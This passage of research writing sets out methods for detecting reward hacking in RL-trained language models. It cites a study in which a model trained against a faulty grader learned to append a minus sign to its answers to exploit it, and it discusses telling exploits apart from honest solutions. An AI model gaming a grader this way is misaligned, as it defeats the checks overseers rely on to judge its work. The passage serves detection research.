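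The reference model should also generate continuations, because the optimized model's own continuations can be misleading about what a handoff would do. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained with a faulty grader that accepted any negative number. The model learned to add a minus sign to its final answer. It gave negative numbers even when forced to answer early in its reasoning, which makes the exploit look like an early choice. But the written reasoning was otherwise normal, so a reference model that took over just before the final answer would probably leave out the minus sign.

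To check whether exploits and honest solutions share tokens, the developer can have the reference model generate only the step where exploits begin, then count exploits and honest solutions separately. The two share that step if both counts fall by the same proportion, but not if the exploits disappear and the honest solutions remain. The developer has to find the step from its context, because the same word can matter in one place and not in another. In *Sparse but Critical*, "the" was among the most common words at positions where the base and RL-trained models disagreed, yet the two models' predictions were nearly identical at most of its occurrences.
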